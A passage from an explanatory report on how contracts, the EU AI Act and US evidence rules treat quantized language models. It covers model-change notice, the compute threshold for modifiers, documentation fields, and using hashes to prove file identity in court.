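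Contracts also need to define when a model has changed. The GSA clause requires contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a language model, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It is unclear whether swapping a 16-bit model for its 4-bit copy counts as a replacement, but it should, since the two can behave differently. A contract could require notice whenever the canonical digest changes, so that quantization triggers a review but a corrected typo in the metadata doesn't. A buyer who has only API access can't compute the digest and would need attested execution or a cryptographic proof.

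### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, and to regulators on request. This documentation covers the model's architecture, training process and licence, among other things. Developers of free and open-source models with public weights are exempt from these duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". Many models that people quantize at home probably qualify for the exemption.

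The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. The usual threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with eight billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

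A third of that is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Most of the computation in quantization goes into the importance matrix, which takes about two operations per weight per token. With 300,000 tokens of sample text, that comes to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, about one 50-millionth of the threshold. Quantizers therefore almost never become providers under this test, and the Act doesn't oblige them to document what they did.

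The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a documentation form with a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash. Another field names any general-purpose models that the developer modified to make this one. A file hash suits the first field, but in the second it can at most identify which version of the parent model the developer used. Neither field helps much with a GGUF file from a third party, because the form describes the developer's release.

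### Hashes in court

US courts accept hashes as evidence that two files are identical. Since December 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) has allowed a party to authenticate data copied from a device or file with a written certificate from a qualified person, who normally doesn't have to testify. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. The rule refers to "a process of digital identification", and the official commentary gives matching hash values as the usual example.

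In a dispute over a quantized model, a party can use this rule to show that the GGUF file an expert analysed is the one copied from the defendant's server, and that the expert compared it with an exact copy of the licensor's release. Investigators should therefore hash both files as soon as they obtain them and again before the analysis.

Rule 902(14) doesn't help to prove that one file came from another, since their hashes differ whether or not the accusation is true. The licensor would normally need an expert witness to explain the weight comparison or the rebuild. Under Rule 702, the licensor must show that the expert's method is more likely than not to be reliable, and published error rates on quantized models would help. For a repacked file, a court might accept a matching canonical digest as proof that the two files hold the same weights in different formats, because the commentary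 on Rule 902(14) leaves room for other reliable methods of identification.
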